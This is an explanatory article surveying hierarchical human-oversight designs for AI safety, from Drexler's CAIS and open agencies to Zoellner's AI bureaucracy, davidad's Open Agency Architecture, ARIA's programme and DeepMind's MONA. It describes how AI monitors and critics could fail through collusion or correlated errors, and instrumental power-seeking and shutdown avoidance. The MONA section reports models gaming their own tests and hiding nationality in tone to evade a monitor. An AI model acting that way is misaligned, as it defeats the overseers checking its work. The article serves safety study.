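# Hierarchical human oversight of specialised AI systems as an approach to alignment

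## The idea: specialised AI systems that answer to human decision makers

Hierarchical oversight is an approach to AI safety in which many AI systems each carry out one limited task, other AI systems coordinate and check their work, and people at the top set the goals and choose among the plans. Supporters hope to get most of the benefits of very capable AI without building any single system that people would have to trust completely.

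Hierarchical oversight is one approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Much alignment research works on the AI system itself, for instance by training it to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Hierarchical oversight instead controls what each system is allowed to do, who sees the result and who decides. It is an open question whether such an arrangement could replace the work of making AI systems trustworthy or only supplement it.

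### One agent with one large goal

An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions or outputs that score best on some objective. A satellite-navigation program, for example, searches possible routes for the one with the shortest travel time. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a much stronger optimiser, which builds a causal model of the world, uses it to predict the outcome of each available action, rates those outcomes, and takes the action with the best rating. A unified agent is a single AI system that plans and acts like this across many domains in pursuit of its own goal. Much of the literature calls it an "AGI agent", after artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any task people routinely do.

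Soares asks the reader to imagine a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, with the job of curing cancer. Its programmers, trying to be careful, give it the goal of finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming that human. Because the clause about harm covers only the patient who receives the cure, the goal does not rule out stealing resources, building robotic laboratories until they damage the biosphere, or kidnapping people to experiment on.

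Soares argues that even if a superintelligent system understood what its programmers meant, this understanding would not make it pursue their goals. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. The programmers would therefore still have to build the intended purpose into the system.

Another reply is to patch the goal by forbidding kidnapping, but this leaves the objective unchanged, so the search moves to the nearest path that the rules still allow. Soares borrows a more general account of the problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If the objective depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables, an optimiser will often push the remaining variables to extreme values if that improves the score even slightly. In the cancer case, the objective depends on the number of tumour cells but not on the state of the biosphere.

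Something similar happened on a small scale in 2002, when Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. Running on real hardware, the algorithm turned the tracks of its own circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The experimenters had not considered that the algorithm could use the tracks.

A clumsy goal becomes dangerous when it leads a system to pursue instrumental goals, which are things that help with almost any other goal. A system told to cure cancer, for example, has reason to acquire money and avoid being switched off, because both help it find a cure. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes Russell's statement that a sufficiently capable system will seek resources and its own survival "not for their own sake, but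 to succeed in its assigned task". On this view, the unified agent can come into conflict with people who want to correct it or turn it off, even without malice or consciousness, because they would interfere with its task.

### The same research as a hierarchy

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) objects to how Soares's example frames the problem. Drexler divides biomedical research into separate tasks: modelling biological systems, developing techniques, running experiments, allocating resources, managing projects and reviewing proposals. Patients, physicians, regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups are also involved. Even one new diagnostic test requires several kinds of competence. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating all this as a single skill for one system to learn, and proposes automating the tasks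 separately.

An AI system that does one piece of the work is a specialist. Drexler calls it a "service", which Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The limit applies to the task and not to the system's knowledge, so a superb translation system might know history, chemistry and a good deal about human motives, but its task ends once it has translated the text. A specialist can also be a powerful optimiser, provided that it optimises for its task, such as finding a better translation of a given page. It may even plan and act. In a talk with the same title as the report, Drexler (2018) counts self-driving cars as both agents and services, and acknowledges that there is no sharp line between the two. A specialist differs from a unified agent in the scope of its goal.

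A cancer programme arranged in levels might run as follows. A research council decides to look for a treatment for one form of leukaemia and sets a budget. It gives the job to a coordinator, an AI system that divides a task, assigns the parts to specialist AI systems and combines the results. One specialist models how the leukaemia cells respond to candidate drugs. Another designs laboratory experiments to test the model's predictions. It receives a question and a list of available equipment, returns a protocol and stops. A third designs a clinical trial, with doses, patient numbers and rules for halting early. AI supervisors, which check the work of other AI systems and report on it, review the results. One might look for errors in the cell model, and another for risks to patients that the trial design understates. The coordinator then gives the council several rival plans, each with its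 costs and risks, and the council picks one, sends them all back or ends the programme.

The council's choice is a meta-level decision, meaning a decision about which goals, plans or systems to use. In the hierarchy, only people make meta-level decisions. They delegate most other decisions, such as adjusting the temperature of an incubator halfway through an experiment, to the specialised AI systems.

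Drexler expects people to be most involved in decisions about money, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, because law and institutional rules already require it there. Human oversight in these areas "is not optional (it is part of the task)". Some AI tools would support this oversight by describing each research proposal's likely consequences for people, and others by predicting which proposals people would object to, so that limited human attention goes to the proposals that need it. No system in such a programme has "cure cancer" as a goal that could lead it to kidnap people. Each has a narrower task, such as writing a protocol or fitting a model.

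Some working systems are already organised roughly this way. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which an AI coordinator, called the "Supervisor agent", reads a scientist's research goal and assigns work to specialist agents, which generate hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and refine the winners. For leukaemia, the team confined the search to a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists reviewed the thirty top-ranked candidates and chose five for laboratory tests, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. In a later round, Co-Scientist had to propose drugs with no earlier evidence in leukaemia, and it received no human feedback as it worked. People still chose which three drugs to test in the laboratory, and one of them worked.

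The lung-cancer example in Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* is even closer to the imagined programme. A virtual Chief Scientific Officer agrees the scope of a question with the user, delegates the analyses to specialists and combines their findings. An AI reviewer evaluates the methods and claims, and asks for more work when the evidence is incomplete. In November 2026 Cancer Research UK began funding an £8 million trial of another such "co-scientist". Three international teams will judge its suggestions, run the most promising experiments themselves and feed the findings back into the system (Pinching, 2026, *Cancer Grand Challenges launches AI research project*). *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in scientific discovery, treats teams of specialised agents under expert oversight as an established category of research tool.

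These systems show that the arrangement is practical for research, but they are much weaker evidence about safety. They produce suggestions that a person must then test in a laboratory, which leaves little room for a catastrophe however the systems are organised. Co-Scientist's specialists also all run on the same general model, Gemini, so "specialist" there refers more to a role than to a kind of system.

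### The argument in six premises

Drexler does not lay the safety case out as a numbered argument, but it rests on five premises, together with a sixth that is easy to leave out:

1. An AI system with a limited task has no reason to seek power.
2. Large tasks divide into limited ones.
3. AI systems can check one another's work.
4. People can judge the options that reach them.
5. People will keep that role, even under competitive pressure.
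6. An organisation made of safe parts is itself safe.

Power-seeking is what makes a unified agent frightening. Drexler argues that instrumental goals such as acquiring resources follow from final goals that are indefinite in scope and concern the indefinite future. A specialised system that must design a trial protocol by Friday with a fixed amount of computing gains nothing from acquiring a second data centre, and trying to would make the protocol worse. Shah notes an exception for subgoals that help before the deadline. In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai objects that a limited planner could still write a dangerous plan for others to carry out. Drexler expects the human organisations that use specialised systems to keep pursuing money and influence.

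Decomposition means splitting a task into parts that can be done separately and then recombined. Drexler points out that firms and large software systems both work this way, with complex services employing and coordinating simpler ones. The safety case requires a little more of decomposition than an ordinary firm does. The parts must be small enough for the limits to be meaningful, and the recombined result must still be what the council asked for.

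Checking matters because no human committee could read everything that such a programme would produce. Drexler would give AI systems opposed jobs, so that one proposes a plan and another looks for faults in it. He holds that this would still work when both systems are far more capable than any person. The critic must be able to recognise a bad plan and must not collude with the proposer.

For decisions at the top of the hierarchy, Drexler argues that a system good enough to make excellent decisions is also good enough to suggest excellent options. His 2018 talk deliberately uses a hard case, military planning. A commander could ask for a set of plans that trade off effect on the opposing force against civilian deaths and international opinion, then choose among them, so no system would have to guess what the commander wants. The leukaemia council would do the same with speed, cost and risk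 to patients. This all assumes that the list of options is not misleading and that the people choosing understand it.

Human decision makers also have to remain the ones who choose. Drexler concedes that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical control, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. He thinks strategy is different, because quality matters more there than speed, and a strategy chosen slowly can still provide for fast action. American nuclear strategy, for example, took shape over decades but allows for a counterstrike within minutes. He predicts that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

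None of this shows that the programme as a whole is safe. Suppose the modelling specialist drops compounds with patchy data, the trial designer recruits from the hospitals with the best records, and a budgeting specialist shortens the follow-up period. Each choice is defensible, and none of the systems is seeking power, but together they could lead to the approval of a drug whose danger to a group of poorer patients never appears in anyone's figures. Drexler argues that a system of many agents need not behave like one big agent, which addresses the fear that the hierarchy might turn into the unified agent it was meant to replace. Other kinds of collective failure remain possible, and Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a question for further study. More recent writers focus on this gap. *Institutional AI* (2026) holds that "a collective of safe agents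 is not a safe collective by default". In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn of harmful group behaviour that may not be predictable from the known properties of the individual agents, and of the difficulty of saying who is accountable for it.

If the hierarchy is meant to replace trustworthy AI systems, all six premises must hold, at least wherever a failure would be catastrophic, because nothing else would catch the error. If it is meant to supplement them, a premise that holds only most of the time still provides some protection. The following sections examine the premises in turn.

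### A forecast and a recommendation

"Drexler's model" often refers to two different claims. One is a forecast that advanced AI will develop as a large collection of specialised systems. The other is a recommendation that developers build it that way because it is safer. Drexler makes both claims openly and calls the overlap fortunate, arguing that developers are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that fits the direction the industry is already moving.

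Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have recently defended this forecast. They argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general by itself, and they credit Drexler with the precedent. Their reasons are largely economic. A frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so they expect a market for cheaper specialists and for software that routes work between them. In their example, one agent produces a financial analysis by sending a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trend. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in a later DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*. They list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with scaling up existing systems, new technical paradigms and AI that improves AI, and several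 of these could happen at once. Shah doubts the longer-run forecast. He expects collections of specialists to come first, but he expects a unified agent to beat them at most tasks once someone can build one.

One can accept the forecast without accepting the recommendation. Tomašev and colleagues think the patchwork is plausible and find it alarming, partly because a network of agents with modest abilities might become generally capable without anyone noticing. If they are right, something like the hierarchy may emerge whether or not it is safe, perhaps without people at the top. If Shah is right, the recommendation could still be sound, but developers would have to give up a more capable design, and somebody would have to make sure they did. The spread of AI co-scientists through cancer research supports the forecast, but supporting the recommendation requires tests in which a specialist,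 a supervisor or a whole hierarchy has a real opportunity to go wrong.

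## The main proposals and what each claims

Much of the discussion about hierarchical human oversight of many AI systems concerns four designs. All four separate the system that proposes a plan from whoever approves it. They differ in how capable each part is allowed to be and how often people make decisions.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler called his 2019 design Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. No fixed list of specialists could cover every task that people will ever want done, so Drexler makes the design comprehensive by including the service of developing new services. Suppose the leukaemia council needs a new tool to predict which patients will relapse. The council describes what it wants. One AI system interprets the request and asks for clarification, others propose and build candidate tools, and others test them. Once the tool is in use, further systems monitor it and collect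 feedback for the next version. The council gains a new specialist without any system having to rewrite itself.

Drexler says that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is effectively equivalent to "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he thinks a pool of services can have that ability even if no single system does. An AGI agent therefore could not offer anything outside the scope of CAIS, since a useful agent would itself count as one of the services. The proposal is hard to refute partly because it defines services this broadly. The substantive dispute is whether developers can build such a pool, and whether its parts would work together as well as the parts of a single system.

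Drexler applies the same idea to AI that improves itself. In 1966 I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design still better ones. Drexler accepts that this feedback could happen but thinks it doesn't require a self-improving agent. AI research consists of tasks such as inventing training methods, building benchmarks and designing chips. If AI can automate human tasks in general, it can automate these one at a time, and each improvement speeds up the rest.

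Drexler argues that people slow such a fast process only when they participate in it, meaning that a person carries out one of the steps while everything else waits. They can also guide the research by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it for signs of trouble, and neither has to delay it. He would therefore let basic research run fast but keep people closely involved in applications that act on the world. The boundary between research and applications is less secure than this suggests, because a flawed training method does no harm in the laboratory, but every application that relies on it may inherit the flaw, and the people monitoring from outside may not have time to find it.

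Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design. A client explains in ordinary language, perhaps with sketches, what they want to build. One AI system turns the explanation into a rough concept, and another turns the concept into a technical specification, consulting the client as the goals become clearer. A search program then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. AI systems help screen the results and compare them with competing designs before anyone puts one into use, and experience in the field informs the next design. No component has the job of improving itself or steering the state of the world.

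The system that proposes designs might still try to influence the client's choice. If its score depends on results in the world, a plan that nobody adopts scores nothing, so the system has a reason to understate the risks. Drexler would instead score each plan on how well it would turn out if the client adopted it. Suppose a plan would score 8 points if adopted, and the client has a one in ten chance of choosing it. Scoring on results gives the plan an expected value of 0.8 points, which the system could raise to as much as 8 by persuading the client. Under Drexler's method, the plan gets 8 points however likely the client is to accept it, so the system gains nothing from persuasion. He acknowledges that competition could undo this, because customers may prefer whichever adviser gives the most appealing advice.

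Drexler writes that the features of CAIS "mitigate but do not solve AGI-control problems". CAIS weakens the reasons for building a unified agent, but services that can build anything useful can also build a dangerous unified agent, and he expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people would have very capable AI services to help them contain it.

### Open agencies

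In 2019 Drexler envisioned many AI systems built for different jobs. Large language models complicated that view, because a single model could translate, summarise documents and write code. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler kept the division of work but changed his account of the systems that would do it.

In Drexler's proposal, people give a goal and limits, such as a budget, in a prompt. Several generative models draft a variety of plans, most of which are discarded. Independent critics compare the rest to help people choose. Agents with limited tasks then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget. Other AI systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan along the way. Drexler points out that people already use AI like this for small jobs such as planning a trip, where it suggests itineraries and makes only the bookings the traveller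 wants. He argues that the pattern also works for building a factory or developing a drug.

Drexler contrasts an open agency with a unified agent on goals, plans, actions and control. A unified agent has its own goals, by default including the pursuit of power, and may defend them against change, whereas an open agency gets its goals from prompts, which people can rewrite. A unified agent can keep its plans secret, perhaps in a form nobody else could read. In an open agency, the system that drafts a plan has to pass it to others that will act on it, so the plan must be in a form they can interpret, and critics can reject it if it is poorly explained. A unified agent carries out its own plan, possibly against opposition, while an open agency divides the actions among many agents. People may get only one chance to set the goals of a dominant unified agent, but they can keep directing and redeveloping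 the parts of an open agency.

Drexler adds that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The same very capable model could fill every role, proposing a trial protocol under one prompt and criticising it under another. He also calls this kind of arrangement a role architecture. It takes little work to set up, because a new role may need only a new prompt. Co-Scientist already works this way.

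A system that knows only how to translate cannot design a virus, but a general model assigned to translate might be able to, and only its instructions, its permissions and the other systems around it would prevent it. If one model both proposes and criticises, it may also miss the same errors in both roles. Drexler proposes making the whole arrangement tolerate faults by acting in small steps and keeping people able to change course. He describes its parts as AI systems that "usually do approximately what humans intend". Building such systems takes some alignment work on the models themselves, so the open agency is, as Drexler presents it, a way to get more safety out of imperfect alignment.

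Drexler also relies on the observation that language models are not goal-seeking agents, though he notes that they can simulate characters who are, including some that have threatened people. This observation fits recent models less well. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job the testers estimated would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The model still had a limited task, as Drexler recommends, but one system both planned the work and carried it out. An open agency would separate those two roles when the stakes are high.

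One reader of Drexler's post doubted that an organisation with so many people could react quickly enough to a hostile AI system. The same reader expected the parts to compete for larger budgets even if each was well behaved, and asked what the proposal adds to the familiar practice of giving an organisation AI tools. A defender replied that the system could run in real time if AI systems evaluated the plans against a model of human preferences, using perhaps 10 to 20 times as much computing power. The reader had assumed that people would make each decision, and withdrew the objection about speed. Drexler's design therefore gains this speed only by replacing people's decisions at the top of the hierarchy with predictions of what they would choose.

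### A bureaucracy with its own police

In *Bureaucracy of AIs*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 9 June, Zoellner (2022) considers a different problem: how a laboratory that already has a question-answering AI system of roughly human ability could get superhuman answers without building a superhuman system. In the simplest version, one copy of the system answers and a second copy checks the answer for errors and risks.

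The full version has five roles. Managers divide a question into smaller problems, problem solvers work on them, and collators combine the results. Inspectors check the work of all three. Police enforce rules meant to stop any AI system from turning against its users, such as a ban on encrypted messages. If the police find hidden messages, they remove the systems responsible, or someone shuts down the whole bureaucracy. In the leukaemia programme's terms, the managers and collators are coordinators, and the inspectors and police are AI supervisors.

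Zoellner illustrates this with a "busy beaver" problem, which asks how long a simple computer program of a given size can run before it stops. Managers would sort the candidate programs into types, problem solvers would determine how long each runs or prove that it never stops, and inspectors would verify the proofs. The example suits the design because a proof is much easier to check than to find.

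The police also need monitoring, as do the police who monitor them. In the proposal, people end this regress by reading a small percentage of the messages between the AI systems and looking for deception, encryption, malevolence or insanity. Justis Mills, who edited the post and whose comments appear in it, predicts that the percentage would have to be too small to be of much use. Zoellner replies that people could inspect a large share of the messages in simulations and a smaller share in real use, because the AI systems would be unable to tell the two apart. Either way, people have a smaller role here than in Drexler's designs, since they ask the question and sample the messages but the bureaucracy decides on the answer.

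Zoellner bases the case for safety partly on a calculation. If tests leave a laboratory 99 per cent confident that a system will not betray it, and each of 300 tasks carries an independent 1 per cent risk, the laboratory has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all of them without a betrayal. Adding an inspector that independently misses one betrayal in 100 lowers the risk per task to one in 10,000 and raises the chance of getting through all 300 to 97 per cent. The 97 per cent figure depends entirely on the two systems failing independently. If both are copies of one model and fail on the same tasks, the inspector adds almost no protection.

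The design also places demanding requirements on its AI systems, which Zoellner calls "weakly aligned". Each must answer truthfully, accept being switched off and not pursue any single objective too hard. It must be unable to inspect or change its own code, and ideally it would barely have a concept of "me". Its ability must stay near the human level on important tasks. Zoellner had in mind a model just large enough to score 1590 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American university entrance test.

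Mills objects that meeting these conditions might be harder than building the bureaucracy, and that anyone who can make an AI system that does not seek power may already have solved most of the alignment problem. Mills thinks a system that aims to perform well has a reason to influence whoever checks its performance. Zoellner answers that the systems have fixed roles and last only as long as the task, so none of them will flatter a superior to get a promotion. That removes some motives found in human offices, but an AI system could still have an incentive to get its current answer past inspection.

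Zoellner thinks a bureaucracy of this kind works best where people can verify the output, as with a fusion reactor, and worst where the answer is subjective, as with a definition of human values. *Bureaucracy of AIs* therefore concedes that solving the alignment problem is probably not a suitable job for it. The post's conclusion is more hopeful, and suggests that a bureaucracy might design slightly more capable AI systems and that people could work towards a full solution in stages. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier concession, because each stage would require judging whether the new system is aligned, which is the kind of question Zoellner thinks a bureaucracy handles badly.

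Zoellner thinks that a bureaucracy limited to human-level AI probably could not solve problems that need superhuman insight, or ideas too large for a human mind to hold. Zoellner also accepts that a laboratory that deliberately kept to weaker models would work more slowly and need more computing. It would be competing with laboratories that used stronger models.

### Davidad's Open Agency Architecture

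In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), the software engineer David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, proposed using mathematical proof where the other designs rely on AI supervisors. His design shares the phrase "open agency" with Drexler's but is much more ambitious. It aims to end the period in which advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe.

The process begins with representatives of the people affected, who use an AI system to help them agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. Other AI systems build a formal model of the world from scientific data, and people review it much as programmers review one another's code. AI systems called elicitors help people express what they want in the language of that model. A planning system then searches for policies, or rules for choosing actions, that do well in the model, while a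 verified simulator tests for ways each policy could go wrong. A bargaining program selects one of the policies. The stakeholders read reports on its likely effects and on what would happen without it, then decide by some form of vote whether to deploy it.

Because nobody knows exactly how the world works, the model contains a set of probability distributions, and a policy has to be safe under every one of them. Suppose scientists cannot tell whether a drug damages the heart in 1 per cent of patients or in 4 per cent, and the limit is 3 per cent. If they average the two estimates, they get 2.5 per cent, and the drug passes. Under davidad's method it fails, because one distribution in the set puts the risk at 4 per cent. More generally, a policy passes only if P(harm | policy, *M*) ≤ ε for every distribution *M* in the set, where ε is the largest acceptable risk.

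The bargaining step also follows a mathematical rule. In a 2023 roadmap for a smaller prototype, Turan, Collins and colleagues, among them davidad, favour Nash bargaining. The program compares each option with a fallback, which is what each stakeholder could expect if they failed to agree, and picks the option with the largest product of gains:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × …

Here *u* is the value of the option to a stakeholder and *d* is the value of the fallback. In Davidad's code for the two-person case, the fallback is a lottery in which one stakeholder, chosen at random, decides alone. Suppose patients value plan A at 10 and plan B at 0, a hospital values them the other way round, and both value plan C at 7. The lottery is worth 5 to each. Plan C gives each a gain of 2, so the product of the gains is 4. No mixture of the plans gives a higher product, so the program recommends plan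 C.

After the vote, people step back much further than in Drexler's designs. A top-level policy takes over, assigns detailed work to short-lived specialists and sets their rewards. Davidad suggests the founding coalition might let this policy run for decades while others work on a more complete solution to alignment. The stakeholders therefore have to make their most important meta-level decision at the start, about a period none of them can foresee in detail.

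In return, davidad hopes for a much stronger guarantee than the other designs offer. A proof that a policy stays within its limits would rule out bad behaviour whatever its cause, including deliberate deception by the planning system. But the proof covers only behaviour in the model, so it protects people only if the model includes everything that matters and the formal limits capture what people care about. Davidad states both conditions as hypotheses, and also hypothesises that checking such large systems is feasible and that time limits can be set to keep a policy from entrenching itself. He expects that if any hypothesis were false, people would find out before deployment, so that the plan would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". But they might not always find out in time, since a model that left out some route to disaster could pass every check.

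A reader who summarised the plan argued that finding a policy this capable may amount to building a powerful general AI system, and that this system would be searching for anything the theorem had failed to exclude. The reader thought such a statement would be valuable even if it could not withstand a superintelligent adversary.

Turan and colleagues think the architecture is worth so much work because they believe that training on human ratings will not be enough by itself, that using AI to help people supervise stronger AI is too difficult to be practical, and that researchers will not be able to reverse-engineer an arbitrary general AI system. These beliefs count against the other designs in this section, which rely on AI systems to check AI systems. The roadmap also warns that formal modelling and proof could slow a company so much that it chooses a riskier path, unless its competitors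 accept the same burden.

### What became of the programme

Davidad took the idea to ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme's original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

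ARIA changed the plan, partly because of AI progress. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The programme had been about to fund a team to train specialised AI systems to use its mathematical tools, but he now expected ordinary commercial models to learn many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the £18 million to developing the tools. Ammann has since taken over as programme director, with davidad staying on as an adviser. Ammann says ARIA also changed the plan because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

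ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page reports another assumption that the programme's organisers now consider false, that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. They dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

The 2026 version still relies on formal proof but applies it to much smaller objects. Fleets of AI agents write software and proofs that it meets a specification, and a small, trusted program checks the proofs. Davidad's leading example in the interview was a firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use. Ammann wants a small human team to steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents. Since the program checks the proofs, people can concentrate on whether the specification requires the right thing and whether its assumptions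 hold.

This is the clearest current case of people working above many AI systems. Its main check is a proof checker, which is not susceptible to flattery or collusion and does not depend on another AI system behaving well. However, a proof checker needs a precise specification, which exists for a firewall but not for the council's question about which patients should bear the risks of a trial. Ammann still lists bargaining between stakeholders among the programme's research topics, but the programme no longer includes a formal model of the whole world.

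### Newer proposals

Several other recent proposals use similar language, though few describe a hierarchy. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman comes close in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), which aims for very capable AI in particular fields such as medicine, with limited autonomy and people in control. It does not specify who would propose, check and approve each decision.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues for "tool AI". He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. Developers could still build tools that lack at least one of the three, such as a highly intelligent but narrow system for designing proteins. People would stay in control of such tools because they use them directly. Aguirre relies less on layers of supervision than on legal limits that would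 stop companies from building systems with all three properties. These limits address a problem that Drexler left open when he predicted that somebody would build a unified agent anyway.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is closer to a forecast with policy advice. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and human work to consist increasingly of controlling AI. Their methods of control include audits, monitoring and giving each system no more access than it needs. People stay in charge in this account, but the AI systems need not be specialised, and ordinary institutions do most of the checking that Drexler assigns to AI critics.

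Google DeepMind's research on delegation deals with the middle of the hierarchy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as of work. It proposes that an agent should hand over a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise divide it further. This rule would help a coordinator in any of the designs above. But the framework lets AI agents delegate to people as well as to other AI agents, so it is equally compatible with a structure that has people at the bottom.

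### The designs compared

The table sets out the four designs and the current version of davidad's programme.

| Design | What people do | What it assumes about its parts | What it claims to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services (2019) | Request services, guide their development and choose among options | Each system focuses on a limited task; diverse critics do not collude | Provides general capability without a unified agent; reduces the danger from such agents but does not remove it |
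| Open agency (2023) | Set goals, choose plans and revise them as results come in | Models usually do roughly what people intend; one capable model may fill several roles | Makes imperfect alignment methods safer to use on large tasks |
| Bureaucracy of AIs (2022) | Ask questions and read a sample of the messages | Human-level systems that are truthful, accept shutdown and do not seek power | Gives superhuman answers where people can verify the output; probably cannot solve alignment |
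| Open Agency Architecture (2022) | Review the world model, negotiate goals and vote on a policy | The planner may be untrustworthy, but the world model, the formal limits and the proof checker must be sound | Prevents a global catastrophe for a fixed period |
| Safeguarded AI (2026 version) | Write and audit specifications | AI agents may make mistakes or cheat; the proof checker must be sound | Makes critical software and some physical systems provably meet their specifications |

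## How limits on a specialised system are meant to make it safe

Drexler's services, Zoellner's bureaucrats and davidad's short-lived specialists all work under limits. Developers can limit the task a system works on, how far ahead its training rewards it for planning, the computing and money it can use, what it knows, and what it remembers from one job to the next. Limits on the task and the time horizon are supposed to remove any reason to seek power, which is the first premise of the safety case. Limits on resources, information and memory remove the means to seek it, so they would still help if a system had picked up a bad goal.

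### Task

Drexler argues that optimising an AI system harder for a narrow task makes it less dangerous, although people often assume the opposite. Engineers who make a car as fast as possible leave no room in it for a busload of passengers. Similarly, if developers reward a system for good trial designs and penalise it for using computing power, it should end up using none to model hospital politics, because that would not improve the designs.

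This works only if the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and the score includes penalties for using resources and for side effects. Drexler points out that developers can set the penalty for computing well above its market price to discourage off-task planning. But they cannot penalise a side effect they have not thought of, which was the problem with Soares's cancer goal. Drexler's partial answer is that distant effects add nothing to the score of a bounded task, so the system has no reason to cause them, though it could still do so by accident.

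The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five instrumental goals that a wide range of agents would share: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and gaining resources. Drexler thinks a system with a bounded task would have no use for any of them.

Drexler concedes that an economy full of AI services would show all five tendencies. For example, developers keep useful systems running and scrap the rest, and systems gain resources by selling services, or by theft and fraud. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a biological term for growth like a plant's towards light, and compares them to the behaviour of an ecosystem, which has no will of its own. This answers the fear of a scheming machine, but is less reassuring to anyone who mainly cares where the resources end up.

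The comparison with cars is weaker for translation, because optimising a system to translate well widens its knowledge. Drexler does not see this as a problem, since the task stays narrow. Translation does not need a formal definition, because the training data and the scoring define it well enough. He also wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but a single language model can now attempt both. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the services model with Drexler at length, expected something like this. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argues that people use mostly the same mental faculties for very different jobs, so if many AI services need similar faculties, it will probably be cheaper to put them in one system.

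A narrow task can also be a bad one. Drexler's example is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and prolonging conversations as much as possible. Optimising it further for that task is unlikely to make it safer.

### Time horizon

A deadline removes a system's reason to scheme for rewards that would come after the deadline, but the system may still scheme for earlier ones, and a longer job gives it more time to do so. Researchers have therefore tried to shorten the time horizon in training, so that a system never learns to act for the sake of later rewards.

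The most developed method is Google DeepMind's "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", described in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes a series of steps that may each look harmless but together earn a high reward in a way its developers would not want.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers train a system to choose the action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ that gives the highest value of

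*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + E[γ*r*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) + γ²*r*(*s*ₜ₊₂, *a*ₜ₊₂) + …]

Here *r* is the reward for a single step, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs to the end of the task, so training reinforces any early action that leads to a later reward, whether or not a person could see why it does.

MONA removes everything after the first term and puts a judgement in its place:

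*r*ᴵ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The first term, *r*ᴵ, rewards the immediate result. The second, *r*ᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

In the team's coding experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Suppose that thorough tests earn a reward of 0.9 and lead to a program that passes half of them, earning 0.5, while easy tests earn 0.8 and lead to a program that passes them all, earning 1. With no discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests, which total 1.8, over thorough ones, which total 1.4. MONA favours thorough tests because it compares only the rewards for the tests themselves, 0.9 and 0.8.

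The real experiment had the same result. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, it received less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards for each step.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The team had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, then used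 that difference in tone to make its decision. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance dropped sharply, but that of the MONA model did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.
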